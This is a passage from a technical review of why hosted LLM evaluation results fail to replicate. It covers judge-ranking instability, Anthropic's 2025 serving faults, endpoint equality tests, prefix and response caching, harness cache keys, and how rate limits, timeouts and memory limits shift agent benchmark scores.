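The fingerprint didn't predict whether rankings would repeat. GPT-4.1's rankings agreed in 85.4% of pairs with the same fingerprint and 88.4% of pairs with different ones. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, but about 12% of its repeated rankings did. A change of fingerprint is still worth recording, but a constant one doesn't show that replies will repeat.

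Zhu and Zhang also ran an open model on their own server, using vLLM 0.11.0 in batch-invariant mode. When they sent requests one at a time, 1.28% of repeated rankings disagreed. With eight streams of other requests running in the background, 10.75% disagreed. These figures exclude malformed rankings. Counting those as disagreements raises the rates to 7.2% and 17.0%.

Batch-invariant kernels should have prevented the increase, and Zhu and Zhang don't establish why they didn't. Batching can't explain the disagreements on the quiet server, where each request ran alone. The batch-invariant mode may not have fully worked for this model, as in Qin and colleagues' tests of Gemma 3 4B, or the server may have reused stored results from earlier prompts. Zhu and Zhang call the kernels "necessary but not sufficient", but they report no run with the mode off, so they haven't shown that the kernels are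 necessary. The test covered one model, one type of GPU and one pattern of load, and the driver version is missing from the records. The test shows that load can cause as much instability as they saw on shared endpoints, but not that load caused it there.

Zhu and Zhang's most important caveat is that their tasks produced the near-ties. A judge may be more stable when one answer is clearly better than the other. In a follow-up, they built wrong solutions with known arithmetic slips and asked the judge to rank them against a correct one. The judge ranked the correct solution higher in 79% of comparisons when the slip changed the answer by 0.1–1%, and in 98.6% when it changed the answer by 10–100%. The kind of slip mattered more than its size. Over four passes a few minutes apart, the judge's verdict varied on 19 of 765 pairs. They warn against comparing that figure with the full-ranking results,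 but it suggests that pairwise verdicts on well-separated answers are much easier to repeat.

Evaluators who need a full ranking can average several rankings. In a simulation based on the same-day results, two independent rankings were identical about 80% of the time. When each ranking was an average of five, the figure was 98%. The simulation used one endpoint's pattern of errors, so evaluators would need to run a separate pilot for another endpoint.

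### Three faults at Anthropic

Zhu and Zhang measured whether answers repeat but did not test whether their quality declines. In August and September 2025, some of Claude's answers got worse while the model names stayed the same. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults and says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context. A routine change in load balancing on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The error was rarer on other hosts, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

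Routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server usually stayed there. This affects the error bar on an agent's score. If each request had a separate 16% chance of reaching the wrong server, nearly every 50-request trial would include some bad replies. With perfectly sticky routing, about 16% of trials would get only bad replies and the rest would get none. The scores would look quite different, even though the share of affected requests is the same.

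A faulty configuration on TPU servers caused the second problem. From 25 August, the servers sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. This affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault came from new code for choosing tokens. Engineers had removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed an error in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes dropped the most likely token, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models.

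Anthropic's own evaluations missed these faults, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Outside evaluators waited even longer for an explanation. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted a status notice describing the Sonnet 4 fault, which had begun five weeks earlier. The status page, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected models only on 12 September. The postmortem gives no benchmark scores, so outsiders cannot correct results from those weeks.

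### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why rerunning a benchmark and comparing scores is a weak way to check an endpoint. Auditors can seldom run enough repeats to detect a quantized model, and a small drop in score might also come from a temperature setting that the provider hasn't disclosed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the generated text itself. Their standard test uses 25 prompts that ask a model to continue a Wikipedia passage. For each prompt, the auditor collects about ten completions of up to 50 tokens from the endpoint and ten from a reference, all at temperature 1. The reference may be a copy of the published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

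The test counts how many positions hold the same token in two completions of the same prompt. It then calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = mean matches within the reference + mean matches within the endpoint − 2 × mean matches between them.

Suppose two reference completions match at 12 positions on average, two endpoint completions also match at 12, and a reference completion and an endpoint completion match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To see whether chance could produce this distance, the auditor shuffles the completions between the two groups many times and recalculates it each time. If very few shuffles give 6 or more, the endpoint probably isn't serving the reference model in the same way.

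In simulations with known changes, such as quantization or a hidden watermark, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 produced different outputs from the weights Meta had published. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were as far from the original's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

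A different output distribution doesn't always mean a different score. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two endpoints' distributions explained only 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both differed from OpenAI's. The paper stresses that passing the test proves little about prompts that weren't used in it.

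*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test of whether an endpoint serves the same model as a reference copy. For each prompt, the test ranks one answer from the endpoint among several from the reference model. If the two models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest. Using only one endpoint answer per prompt saves paid queries, but the auditor needs the reference model's weights, so the test doesn't suit closed models.

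In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a test cheap enough to run every hour. They send the single letter "x" and record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens, then average ten replies from each period and test whether the averages have changed. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao's test. They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found, for example, nine likely changes among 14 endpoints at Fireworks and 11 among 71 at Chutes. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects to many providers, return log probabilities.

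Near-ties, which ruined Zhu and Zhang's rankings, make good probes for the other endpoints. Suppose a model's two leading tokens have equal scores, so each has a 50% chance of being chosen. At a temperature of 0.01, an update that raises one score by 0.05 increases that token's chance to 99.3%. If one token had already led by 1, the same update would have no visible effect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change vanishes when one token leads and, in almost all cases, grows without limit when tokens tie.

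They find such prompts by sending short random inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those whose replies don't all start with the same token. This worked on 78% of 131 endpoints. They then record 50 replies to each of five prompts and later compare three new replies per prompt with that record. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. In one case, Together AI's public changelog confirmed that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 now went to Ministral-3-14B, a larger model.

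Probes this sensitive react to new hardware or software as well as new weights, and their results don't show which of these changed. An evaluator still has to find out whether the change affects the score.

### Running an evaluation on a hosted model

The following procedure combines these results. No study has tested it as a whole, and the window length and thresholds are starting points.

1. Use a dated model identifier, call one host directly and save the model name from every reply. A dated name is safer than a general one, which the provider can point at a new version. It still fixes only the weights, which is why it ranks in the middle of Zhu and Zhang's three levels of model identity. They quote Anthropic's documentation, which warns of "minor differences in observable behavior" under a fixed identifier.

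2. Check that the endpoint obeys the settings. Among the services Zhu and Zhang tried, one refused temperature zero, one refused a seed, and one exceeded its token limit 39-fold.

3. Choose two sets of probe prompts. The larger set can follow Gao's design, with 25 prompts resembling the real tasks and ten answers to each, and is for use before and after the run. The smaller set, for use during the run, can be five near-tied prompts with three one-token answers each. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set for all models instead, which avoids a new search at each endpoint. Send both sets at different hours over several days before the evaluation, to learn how much the results normally vary.

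4. Divide the run into windows of perhaps an hour, with the small probe set at the start and end of each. Within a window, send each task to all the models under comparison at nearly the same time and in random order. If model A runs on Monday and model B on Tuesday, any difference between the days becomes part of the gap between the models. Interleaving removes that difference when both models share it, as with a slow network. It can't cancel a fault on A's servers alone, so the probes must cover each model separately.

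5. Write the rule for discarding a window before the run starts, and base it only on the probes. A reasonable rule is to repeat any probe check that looks worse than 95% of the pilot checks, and discard the window if the repeat does too. With one check per window and no repeats, a healthy endpoint would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in 24 windows. Requiring two independent alarms reduces this to about 6%. Two checks per window roughly double that lower figure. Discard every model's trials from the window, run them again, and report the score with and without the discarded data.

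6. If the probes shift and stay shifted, stop discarding windows. The endpoint has probably changed, so the evaluator should start again or report the results before and after the change separately.

Small probe sets will usually miss faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of traffic, a set of 15 probe requests would have had about an 11% chance of including at least one misrouted request. Evaluators should therefore record the time of every request and check the provider's incident reports again some weeks after the run.

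## Prefix caches, response caches and stored grades

Computation saved from earlier prompts may explain why Zhu and Zhang's judge sometimes changed its rankings even on a quiet server. A prefix cache lets a server reuse its computation for the start of a prompt, but the model still writes a new answer. A response cache lets a harness reuse a whole answer without calling the model. Some harnesses store grades in the same way.

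### How a prefix cache works

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a key and a value for every token, both of which are lists of numbers. The model uses them to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. In nearly all chat models, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts with the same first 1,000 tokens therefore have the same keys and values for those tokens, so the server can compute them once and keep them. OpenAI says its cache stores these numbers, not the text, and reuses them only if the whole beginning of the prompt matches.

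Agents benefit most from prefix caching, because they resend the whole conversation at every step and add little to it. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* says caching can cut the wait for the first token by up to 80% and the cost of input tokens by up to 90%. It also says that OpenAI can send a request to a server that has already processed the same prefix, so earlier traffic can affect which server handles the request.

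Reusing cached keys and values can change results only through rounding. Suppose an agent wrote a 300-token reply in its previous step. The server computed the keys and values for those tokens one token at a time, as it generated them. Without a cache, it would process the conversation again and compute all 300 together, often with a different kernel, so it might add the numbers in a different order and round them differently. A server might also store the cached numbers with fewer bits than it uses to compute them.

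### Cached and recomputed prefixes in agent tasks

In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) measured how often this changes what an agent does. The test used 80 episodes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model handles several user requests by calling tools. Each episode took about ten server requests. Patodiya ran three open models on both vLLM and llama.cpp, an open-source engine that can run quantized models on ordinary graphics cards. The server always picked the most likely token and processed one request at a time, so neither sampling nor batching could cause differences.

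With prefix reuse off, Patodiya ran each of ten combinations of engine, model and weight format twice. All 277,280 tokens and their reported probabilities matched. With reuse on, many episodes diverged. In the main test, Patodiya ran Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp in four weight formats, served the episodes in ten random orders with a new server each time, and compared the results with a run without reuse. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on 200 grade-school mathematics problems, each needing only one reply.

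| Weights | Episodes that diverged, mean of ten orders | Range across orders | Mathematics answers whose text differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 35.0–40.0% | 3.5% |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 57.5–61.3% | 44.5% |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 80.0–85.0% | 41.5% |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 72.5–81.2% | 48.0% |

Agents are more exposed than single questions because an episode contains several requests, and any of them can change. For the 16-bit model, if each of ten requests had an independent 3.5% chance of changing, about 30% of episodes would diverge, close to the 37.4% in the table. The same calculation fails for the 4-bit model, where it predicts that over 99% would diverge. Tool calls and worked mathematics answers are different kinds of text, so the rate for one is only a rough guide to the rate for the other.

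Quantized weights could increase divergence by making near-ties more common or the disturbance larger. Patodiya found that near-ties were only about 1.2 times as common at three bits as at 16, while the average change in the gap between the two leading tokens was 4.9 times as large. Patodiya also converted the 4-bit weights back to 16-bit numbers and ran them through the 16-bit kernels. Divergence fell from 81.9% to 33.4%, close to the original 16-bit model's 37.5% on the same orders. The extra divergence therefore comes mainly from the way llama.cpp calculates with quantized weights, and other engines may behave differently.

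### State left on the server

Evaluators who repeat a test usually compare two cached runs, and a second, server-level cache in llama.cpp can make them differ. Since October 2025, llama.cpp has by default kept whole conversation states in the host's memory. For each new request, it looks for the stored conversation with the most similar beginning. In Patodiya's test of the 4-bit model, 31 of 80 episodes changed between two consecutive cached runs. With that cache off and ordinary prefix reuse still on, only the first episode changed, because it started with an empty cache in the first run and a leftover prefix in the second.

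Traffic between the two runs increased the effect. When Patodiya inserted a complete run without prefix reuse, 62 episodes changed instead of 31. With the server-level cache off, the inserted run made no difference. Episode order seems to matter too. With five random orders, 20.0% to 28.7% of episodes changed, compared with 38.8% with the standard order. The standard order ran on a different machine, which may explain part of the gap. In all six orders, the first quarter of the run had the most changes.

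vLLM has no such second cache, but its ordinary prefix cache survives from one run to the next on the same server. Two cached runs on one vLLM server differed on 7 to 22 of 80 episodes, depending on the model and session. They differed on none when each run had a new server. This makes leftover prefixes a plausible cause of the disagreements on Zhu and Zhang's quiet server, though not a proven one, since they were using vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

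To test whether any randomness remained, Patodiya set the cache to a known state before each comparison. The server answered each of 100 mathematics problems four times, twice with a recomputed prefix and twice with a cached one, in three sessions for each weight format. The recomputed answers always matched each other, as did the cached answers, but cached answers differed from recomputed ones on 2 problems with 16-bit weights, 43 with 8-bit, 43 with 4-bit and 60 with 3-bit. These counts were the same in every session. On this setup, the output depends only on the request and the state of the cache. Repeating a run is difficult because the request doesn't include that state and the server doesn't clear it by default.

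llama.cpp's cache-erase command reported success but left the cached data in place, as the counts of cached tokens in later replies showed. Patodiya instead used a setting that forces the server to recompute a request, and confirmed that all 2,400 recomputed requests had used no cached tokens. vLLM 0.11.0 left the cached-token count blank in its replies, although its log showed a hit rate of up to 99.1%. An evaluator should therefore confirm that a reset worked before relying on it, and check the engine's log if the replies contain no count.

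### What happens to the score

The agent episodes can't show whether caching changes scores, because the models solved only 1.2% to 18.8% of them. On the mathematics problems, 1,300 comparisons between a cached and a recomputed answer included 20 in which only one of the two was right. The cached answer was right in 13 and the recomputed one in seven. Accuracy was 0.46 percentage points higher with caching, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 1.15, so Patodiya found no detectable net change. None of the 200 answers from the 16-bit model changed between right and wrong. Verma's comparison had a similar pattern.

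However, Patodiya cites an earlier study by Chodavarapu and Xu in which caching shifted accuracy in a consistent direction under most conditions. Chodavarapu and Xu didn't check whether repeated runs gave the same answers, either with the cache or without it. One vLLM user reported that accuracy fell from about 78% to 60% on a particular workload with the cache on. The developers closed the report without a systematic study, so the cause may have been a software bug largely unrelated to rounding.

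None of these tests was run on a large hosted system. Patodiya's models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and ran on a single consumer graphics card with no other traffic. On a shared endpoint, other customers' requests compete for cache space and can push out a stored prefix, so answers might depend more on earlier traffic, but Patodiya neither measured nor claimed this. The 82.5% figure is not an estimate for a commercial service. It also counts episodes whose text changed, many of which would have received the same grade.

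### Caches shared between customers

The first token arrives sooner when the server reuses a prefix, so outsiders can learn about hosted caches by measuring response times. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this to test whether customers share a cache.

For a baseline, they sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, which no one else was likely to have sent. To try to produce a cache hit, one account sent such a prompt up to 25 times, and a second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a new ending. They limited replies to one token so that the response time mostly reflected how long the server took to read the prompt. They collected 250 response times of each kind, which should have the same distribution if the accounts don't share a cache. To compare them, they used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between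 two cumulative distributions, and required a gap that chance would produce less than once in 100 million tests.

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of 17 providers. At seven of them, customers in different organisations shared a cache. One of the seven was OpenAI, where the shared cache served an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. GPT-4o mini shared its cache only within an organisation, which matched OpenAI's documentation. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the test can miss a cache. DeepSeek's replies reported cached tokens, but the researchers couldn't detect its cache from timing. Detection also got worse with prompts shorter than about 1,000 tokens.

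There is little direct evidence that a cache hit can change a hosted model's numbers, but the audit includes some. Gu and colleagues sent OpenAI's embedding model the same text 25 times in a row. In one series, the replies that took less than 40 milliseconds all began with 0.00535751, while most of the slower ones began with 0.00534875. *Prompt caching*, a third-party copy of OpenAI's documentation, states that caching doesn't influence generated tokens or the final response. An embedding model generates no tokens, so this result doesn't strictly contradict the documentation, but evaluators have reason to test the claim before relying on it.

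At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues contacted them, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. OpenAI fixed its embedding model and says that organisations don't share prompt caches. Microsoft, whose Azure service was among the seven, now says that Azure subscriptions don't share them either.

A company that forwards requests to several providers can undo this separation. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) audited one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that called them directly. Fahey did find sharing when the same requests went through OpenRouter, which uses its own account with each provider, so all its customers look like one. On Groq, every reply that gave a count of cached tokens showed a hit on another customer's prompt. On OpenAI, 4.8% of requests did. That is far below the 50% threshold Fahey had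 set for this kind of evidence, but the prompts were random, so accidental matches are very unlikely. The caches were separate again when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys.

Separate caches limit whose traffic can affect a run, but colleagues on the same account still share one. If they use the same harness, their prompts begin with the same instructions and tool descriptions, so one person's run can fill the cache for another's. Using a separate organisation account for each evaluation and calling the provider directly avoids this. It also helps protect secret test prompts. Gu and colleagues couldn't reconstruct other customers' prompts, but someone sharing a cache can time responses to confirm a guess about what another user recently sent.

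### What goes into a response-cache key

Before sending a request, a harness with a response cache computes a key from parts of the request and looks for a stored answer under that key. If two requests differ only in something the key omits, the second gets the first one's answer.

UK AISI's *Caching* documents the optional response cache in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation harness. The cache key includes the model name and address, the full message history, the generation settings, the available tools and the trial number, which Inspect calls an epoch. Five trials of one task therefore get five separate answers, unless the user sets `per_epoch=False`. Cached answers expire after a week by default.

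lm-evaluation-harness' *LM Base Class* shows a much shorter key, made from the type of request, the prompt and the generation settings. It contains no model name, so two models that use the same cache file can receive each other's answers if their requests match. It contains no trial number either. Instead, the harness ignores stored answers when a setting called `do_sample` is on. Going by the code, a task that sets a temperature above zero but leaves out `do_sample` has no such protection. If the harness sends five repeats together and the cache is empty, it gets five answers, but it saves each under the same key, overwriting the one before. When the evaluator runs the test again, all five repeats return the last answer saved.

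HELM, a harness from Stanford University, leaves more to the user, who can set a field called `random` in each request. According to HELM's *Model request API*, requests with different values in that field should get different answers. HELM also records whether each result came from the cache and when it sent the request, since the model behind an endpoint may change. NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator computes its cache key from the request data alone, so identical requests share an answer when its cache is on.

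Leaving the system prompt out of the cache key can make an intervention look useless. If an evaluator adds a safety instruction to the system prompt, the harness returns the answers it cached before the change, and the evaluator concludes that the instruction had no effect. Inspect avoids this by including the whole message history in the key.

Omitting a tool's version from the cache key matters less when the harness caches individual replies. If an updated search tool returns different text, that text becomes part of the next prompt and produces a new key. The harness can still return stale replies up to that point, but not after it. If the harness instead caches the result of a whole task under a key that omits the tool's version, the stored score stays the same however much the tool changes. LatticeFlow AI's *Caching* describes an evaluation product that reuses stored task results by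 default, with a separate policy for ignoring them.

A cache can also mix answers from different versions of a model. UK AISI warns that a general name such as `gpt-5.5` can point to different versions over time while the cache key stays the same. If an evaluator adds 200 tasks to a test after an update, the old tasks may keep the old version's answers while the new tasks get the new version's, so the final score describes neither version. Evaluators can prevent this by using a model name that includes the version's date.

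A response cache can also sit between the harness and the provider, and turning off the harness's own cache does not disable it. Helicone lets customers exclude chosen fields from the cache key. LiteLLM's *Caching* describes an option that returns a stored answer when a new prompt is similar to an old one. Two mathematics problems that differ by one number might count as similar, so this option is unsuitable for tests.

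### Five repeats of one stored answer

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tasks five times each, and the model has a 50% chance of passing each task. If all 500 trials are independent, the standard error of the score is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points. If the five repeats of each task return the same stored answer, the run contains only 100 independent results and the standard error is √(0.25/100), or 5 points. The variance is then five times what it would be with 500 independent trials, a ratio called the design effect.

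The results file won't show the larger error. A formula that treats its 500 rows as separate trials still gives an error of 2.2 points. If the evaluator estimates the noise from differences between repeats of the same task, the estimate is zero, because the repeats are identical. The correct sample size counts only one trial per task.

As in Anthropic's example of three linked trials, the model also looks more consistent than it is. The share of tasks it passes every time rises from 3% to 50%, while the share it passes at least once falls from 97% to 50%.

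Reused replies can be harder to notice when the model is acting as an agent. If a tool prints the current time, five trials might begin with the same stored reply and then diverge because the different times change the next prompt. The trials would no longer look identical, but they would still share their first decision, which may have determined the rest. Evaluators should therefore check whether each reply came from the cache as well as whether the final results vary.

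### Grades that outlive their rubric

If a harness caches a judge's replies under the full prompt, editing the rubric changes the cache key, so the harness queries the judge again. A harness that stores grades under only the task name or the answer text will reuse grades from the old rubric. Suppose the old rubric passes 70% of a model's answers and a stricter one passes 50%. If the evaluator switches rubrics after grading 400 of 500 answers and the harness keeps the 400 stored grades, the reported pass rate is (400 × 70% + 100 × 50%) / 500 = 66%, which neither rubric would give for the whole set.

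Comparisons between models can be even more misleading. If an evaluation reuses the old grades for last month's model but applies the stricter rubric to an equally good new model, the old model appears to lead by 20 points. Updating the judge, or the code that extracts a verdict from its reply, can have the same effect.

According to *Response Cache*, the documentation for the lmms-eval harness, the key for a stored answer includes a fingerprint of the task's configuration and prompt code, so editing either produces a new key. The key for a stored grade can likewise cover the answer, the rubric, the judge's dated name and settings, and the grading code. If any of these changes, the evaluator should grade every model's answers again. Stored grades also hide variation in the judge's grading, which changed the result on 21.2% of prompts in Yorke's test.

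### Controls, and when to use a cache

Keeping records and using better cache keys add the least overhead. Adding the trial number to a key leads to more model calls, but the evaluator meant to run those trials anyway. The table gives the other main options in rough order of overhead. The overhead figures come from Patodiya's tests of a 4-bit model on llama.cpp, with one request at a time, except where the table lists another source.

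| Control | Cost | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Record cache settings and the cached-token count of every reply | Almost none | Everything, but the evaluator can trace some differences later |
| Include the trial number, dated model name and rubric in the keys | Only the calls that the test needs | Effects of the prefix cache |
| Turn off llama.cpp's server-level cache | 5% more time per request | Results that depend on the prefix left by the previous task |
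| Restart the server before each run | 2.2 seconds | Results that depend on the order of tasks |
| Overwrite the cache with a fixed prompt before each task | Not measured | Differences between cached and recomputed prefixes |
| Turn off prefix reuse | Three times as long per request | Nothing in these tests |
| Turn off prompt caching on a hosted model | About four times the input cost in UK AISI's example | Effects of batching, hardware and updates |

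The fourfold figure comes from an example in UK AISI's documentation, in which 11,442 input tokens were read from the cache, 1,711 were written to it and 22 were processed normally. UK AISI says that Anthropic charges 90% less than normal for reading a cached token and about 25% more for writing one. The input therefore costs as much as about 3,300 normally processed tokens, compared with 13,175 without caching. According to UK AISI, Anthropic is the only provider that lets users turn its cache off.

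With other providers, an evaluator can wait for the cache to clear. Microsoft removes ordinary prompt caches within an hour of their last use, though its extended option keeps them longer. Waiting an hour between two runs lets them start from a similar state if nobody else on the account sends the same prefix. Adding random text to the start of each prompt would also prevent reuse, but the model would no longer be answering the original prompt.

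A deterministic mode can remove the rounding difference while keeping the cache, if its kernels process cached and recomputed prefixes in the same way. Patodiya notes that SGLang reports this for two of its three attention kernels. SGLang ran its published speed tests with the prefix cache off, so they don't measure how much the mode slows inference with the cache on.

Response caching is legitimate when the evaluator wants to keep the model's answers fixed. UK AISI recommends it for developing a grader, and Patodiya's study shows why. The study's first grader accepted only one answer format and marked 13% to 37% of the recomputed answers wrong solely because of their format. This made the number of flips about four times too high. Patodiya then regraded the saved answers without calling the model again. Generating new answers would have made it hard to separate changes in the grading from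 changes in the model's output.

Resuming an interrupted run is another good use, provided that the cache key includes the trial number and the model version hasn't changed. In either case, the evaluator should report the date of the original answers and count each answer only once, because reading saved answers from a cache doesn't replicate a result.

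## Rate limits, timeouts, retries and machine resources

A real replication needs new trials, and 500 half-hour trials run one after another would take more than ten days, so harnesses run many at once. These trials share one account's quota at the model provider, and often one machine's processors, memory and network connection. When they need more than is available, some slow down and others crash, and either can change the score.

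### How a token quota can fail a trial

Providers limit how many tokens an account can use per minute. Suppose the limit is 2 million and each trial uses 1 million in total. Two trials can then finish each minute, however many are running. If a trial takes 30 minutes without delays, the account can run 2 × 30 = 60 at once without slowing them. With 120 running, each gets tokens at half the speed and takes 60 minutes. A 45-minute timeout would stop these trials three-quarters of the way through, although they would have finished in 30 minutes if no more than 60 had been running.

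In this example, when N trials are running and N is above 60, each trial makes only 45 × 60/N minutes of normal progress before the 45-minute limit. That is 30 minutes with 90 trials and 22.5 with 120. Real tasks vary in length, so the short ones still pass and the long ones fail. Once fewer than 60 trials remain, they run at full speed, so a task's place in the queue can affect its result. If a colleague starts another evaluation on the same account, it slows the first one just as extra trials would, but the first evaluation's settings don't show this.

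The provider refuses requests above the quota, and the harness waits before trying again. According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, the first wait in Inspect is 3 seconds, and the waits grow exponentially to about 25 minutes for the tenth. If they double each time, ten refusals in a row add about 51 minutes, which is more than the time limit in the example. A few unlucky trials may therefore lose far more time than the rest.

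Inspect now tries to avoid refused requests by adjusting how many it sends at once. By default it starts at 20 simultaneous requests per model, raises the number towards 100 while the provider keeps up, and cuts it by a fifth after a refusal. Two runs with identical settings can therefore run at different speeds, but the log records each change and its reason. If the number is set very low and many trials share the few connections, a trial may wait more than five minutes between requests. By then Anthropic may have deleted the trial's prefix cache, in which case its next request uses more of the input quota.

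A busy processor can produce errors that look like network faults. According to UK AISI, heavy computation can pause the harness for seconds at a time. Most providers' software allows five seconds to set up a connection, so the deadline can expire during the pause even though the connection succeeded. Inspect allows 60 seconds instead.

### Clock time and working time

A wall-clock limit counts all the time from the start to the end of a trial, including time spent waiting for quota. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes this option, `time_limit`, and an alternative, `working_limit`. The working limit excludes time spent waiting for a model connection or a free sandbox, failed requests that the harness retries, and the pauses before retries. In the quota example, a 45-minute working limit would let all 120 trials finish, because each would spend 30 minutes working and 30 minutes waiting.

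A working limit removes only some of the effects of load. A request that succeeds slowly counts in full as work, and so does a test suite slowed by other containers using the processor. With some providers, Inspect can't separate a successful request from the retries before it, so the retries count as well. Inspect can also miss work, such as a process that the agent leaves running in the background while waiting for a reply. A trial can therefore run much longer than its working limit, and UK AISI recommends setting a wall-clock limit too. Its example allows 10 minutes of work within 30 minutes of clock time.

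When a trial reaches a limit, Inspect grades whatever the agent has produced, nearly always as incorrect, and doesn't treat the limit as an error. A run can therefore report no errors even if many trials failed because too many requests were sharing a quota. To find these trials, an evaluator needs to count those that reached a limit and check how long each one spent waiting.

Evaluators can also limit the number of tokens or model calls, which doesn't penalise a trial for running on a slow server. However, a token limit favours models that write less.

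Some benchmarks also tell the agent what limits it has. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents solve tasks by entering commands in a terminal, has told agents their time limit since version 3.0. If half of that time goes on waiting, the agent has less time to work than it planned for. *AOS-Bench* (2026) includes the number of processor cores and the amount of memory in the prompt, so anyone who changes the container must change the prompt to match.

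### How much time limits affect scores

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 timed out. The share was 68% in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, though the harnesses ran different sets of models.

To test whether more time would help, they extended the limits to as much as 32 times the original. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. The longer limits closed most of that gap, and for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini they narrowed the gap from 30 points to 5. The standard limits had made Terminus-2 look less capable when it was mainly slower. A crowded quota could create a similar gap if it slowed one harness more than another.

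In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) removed the time and memory limits from Terminal-Bench 2. Scores rose by roughly 5–10% across the models they tested. They treat these scores as an upper bound on performance.

An early leaderboard dispute shows why entrants need the same limits. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains why the team removed a score from OpenBlock Labs that seemed to qualify for first place. The company had set a 30-minute limit for every task, although the benchmark's own limit for most tasks was five minutes. This gave its agent more time on 75 tasks and less on three. The company quickly resubmitted results with the correct limits and returned to first place, so its lead didn't depend on the extra time. Nobody could tell that from the original score.

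### Anthropic's memory experiment

Container software lets users set both the amount of memory guaranteed to a container and the hard limit at which the system kills it. If the two values are the same, a brief spike in memory use can end a trial that would otherwise have passed.

*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark specifies how much memory and processor capacity each task gets. Anthropic had guaranteed each container that amount and also set it as the hard limit, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed it temporarily.

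In February 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that used the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specification to no cap. The table shows three of the settings.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specification | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
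| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources up to about three times the specification prevented crashes but barely changed the score. Most trials that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway, because the agent wasn't on its way to a correct solution.

Above the threefold limit, extra resources made the tasks easier. Between that limit and no cap, errors fell by 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4 points. Even if every trial saved from a crash had passed, that would explain less than half of the increase. The rest must have come from trials that would have finished without crashing under the threefold limit but failed the task. Anthropic attributes this to agents being able to install large software packages, start resource-intensive processes and run memory-intensive tests.

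In one task, `bn-fit-modify`, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some language models start by installing a large set of Python data-science packages, and if the memory limit is tight, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library. The memory limit therefore determines which approach succeeds, and it can change the gap between two models as well as their scores.

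The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in real software. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and varied the memory up to five times the baseline. Scores rose steadily with memory, but the total gain was only 1.54 points, probably because these tasks need fewer resources. On Terminal-Bench, the effect was in the same direction for other Claude models but varied in size. Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested for it in models from other companies.

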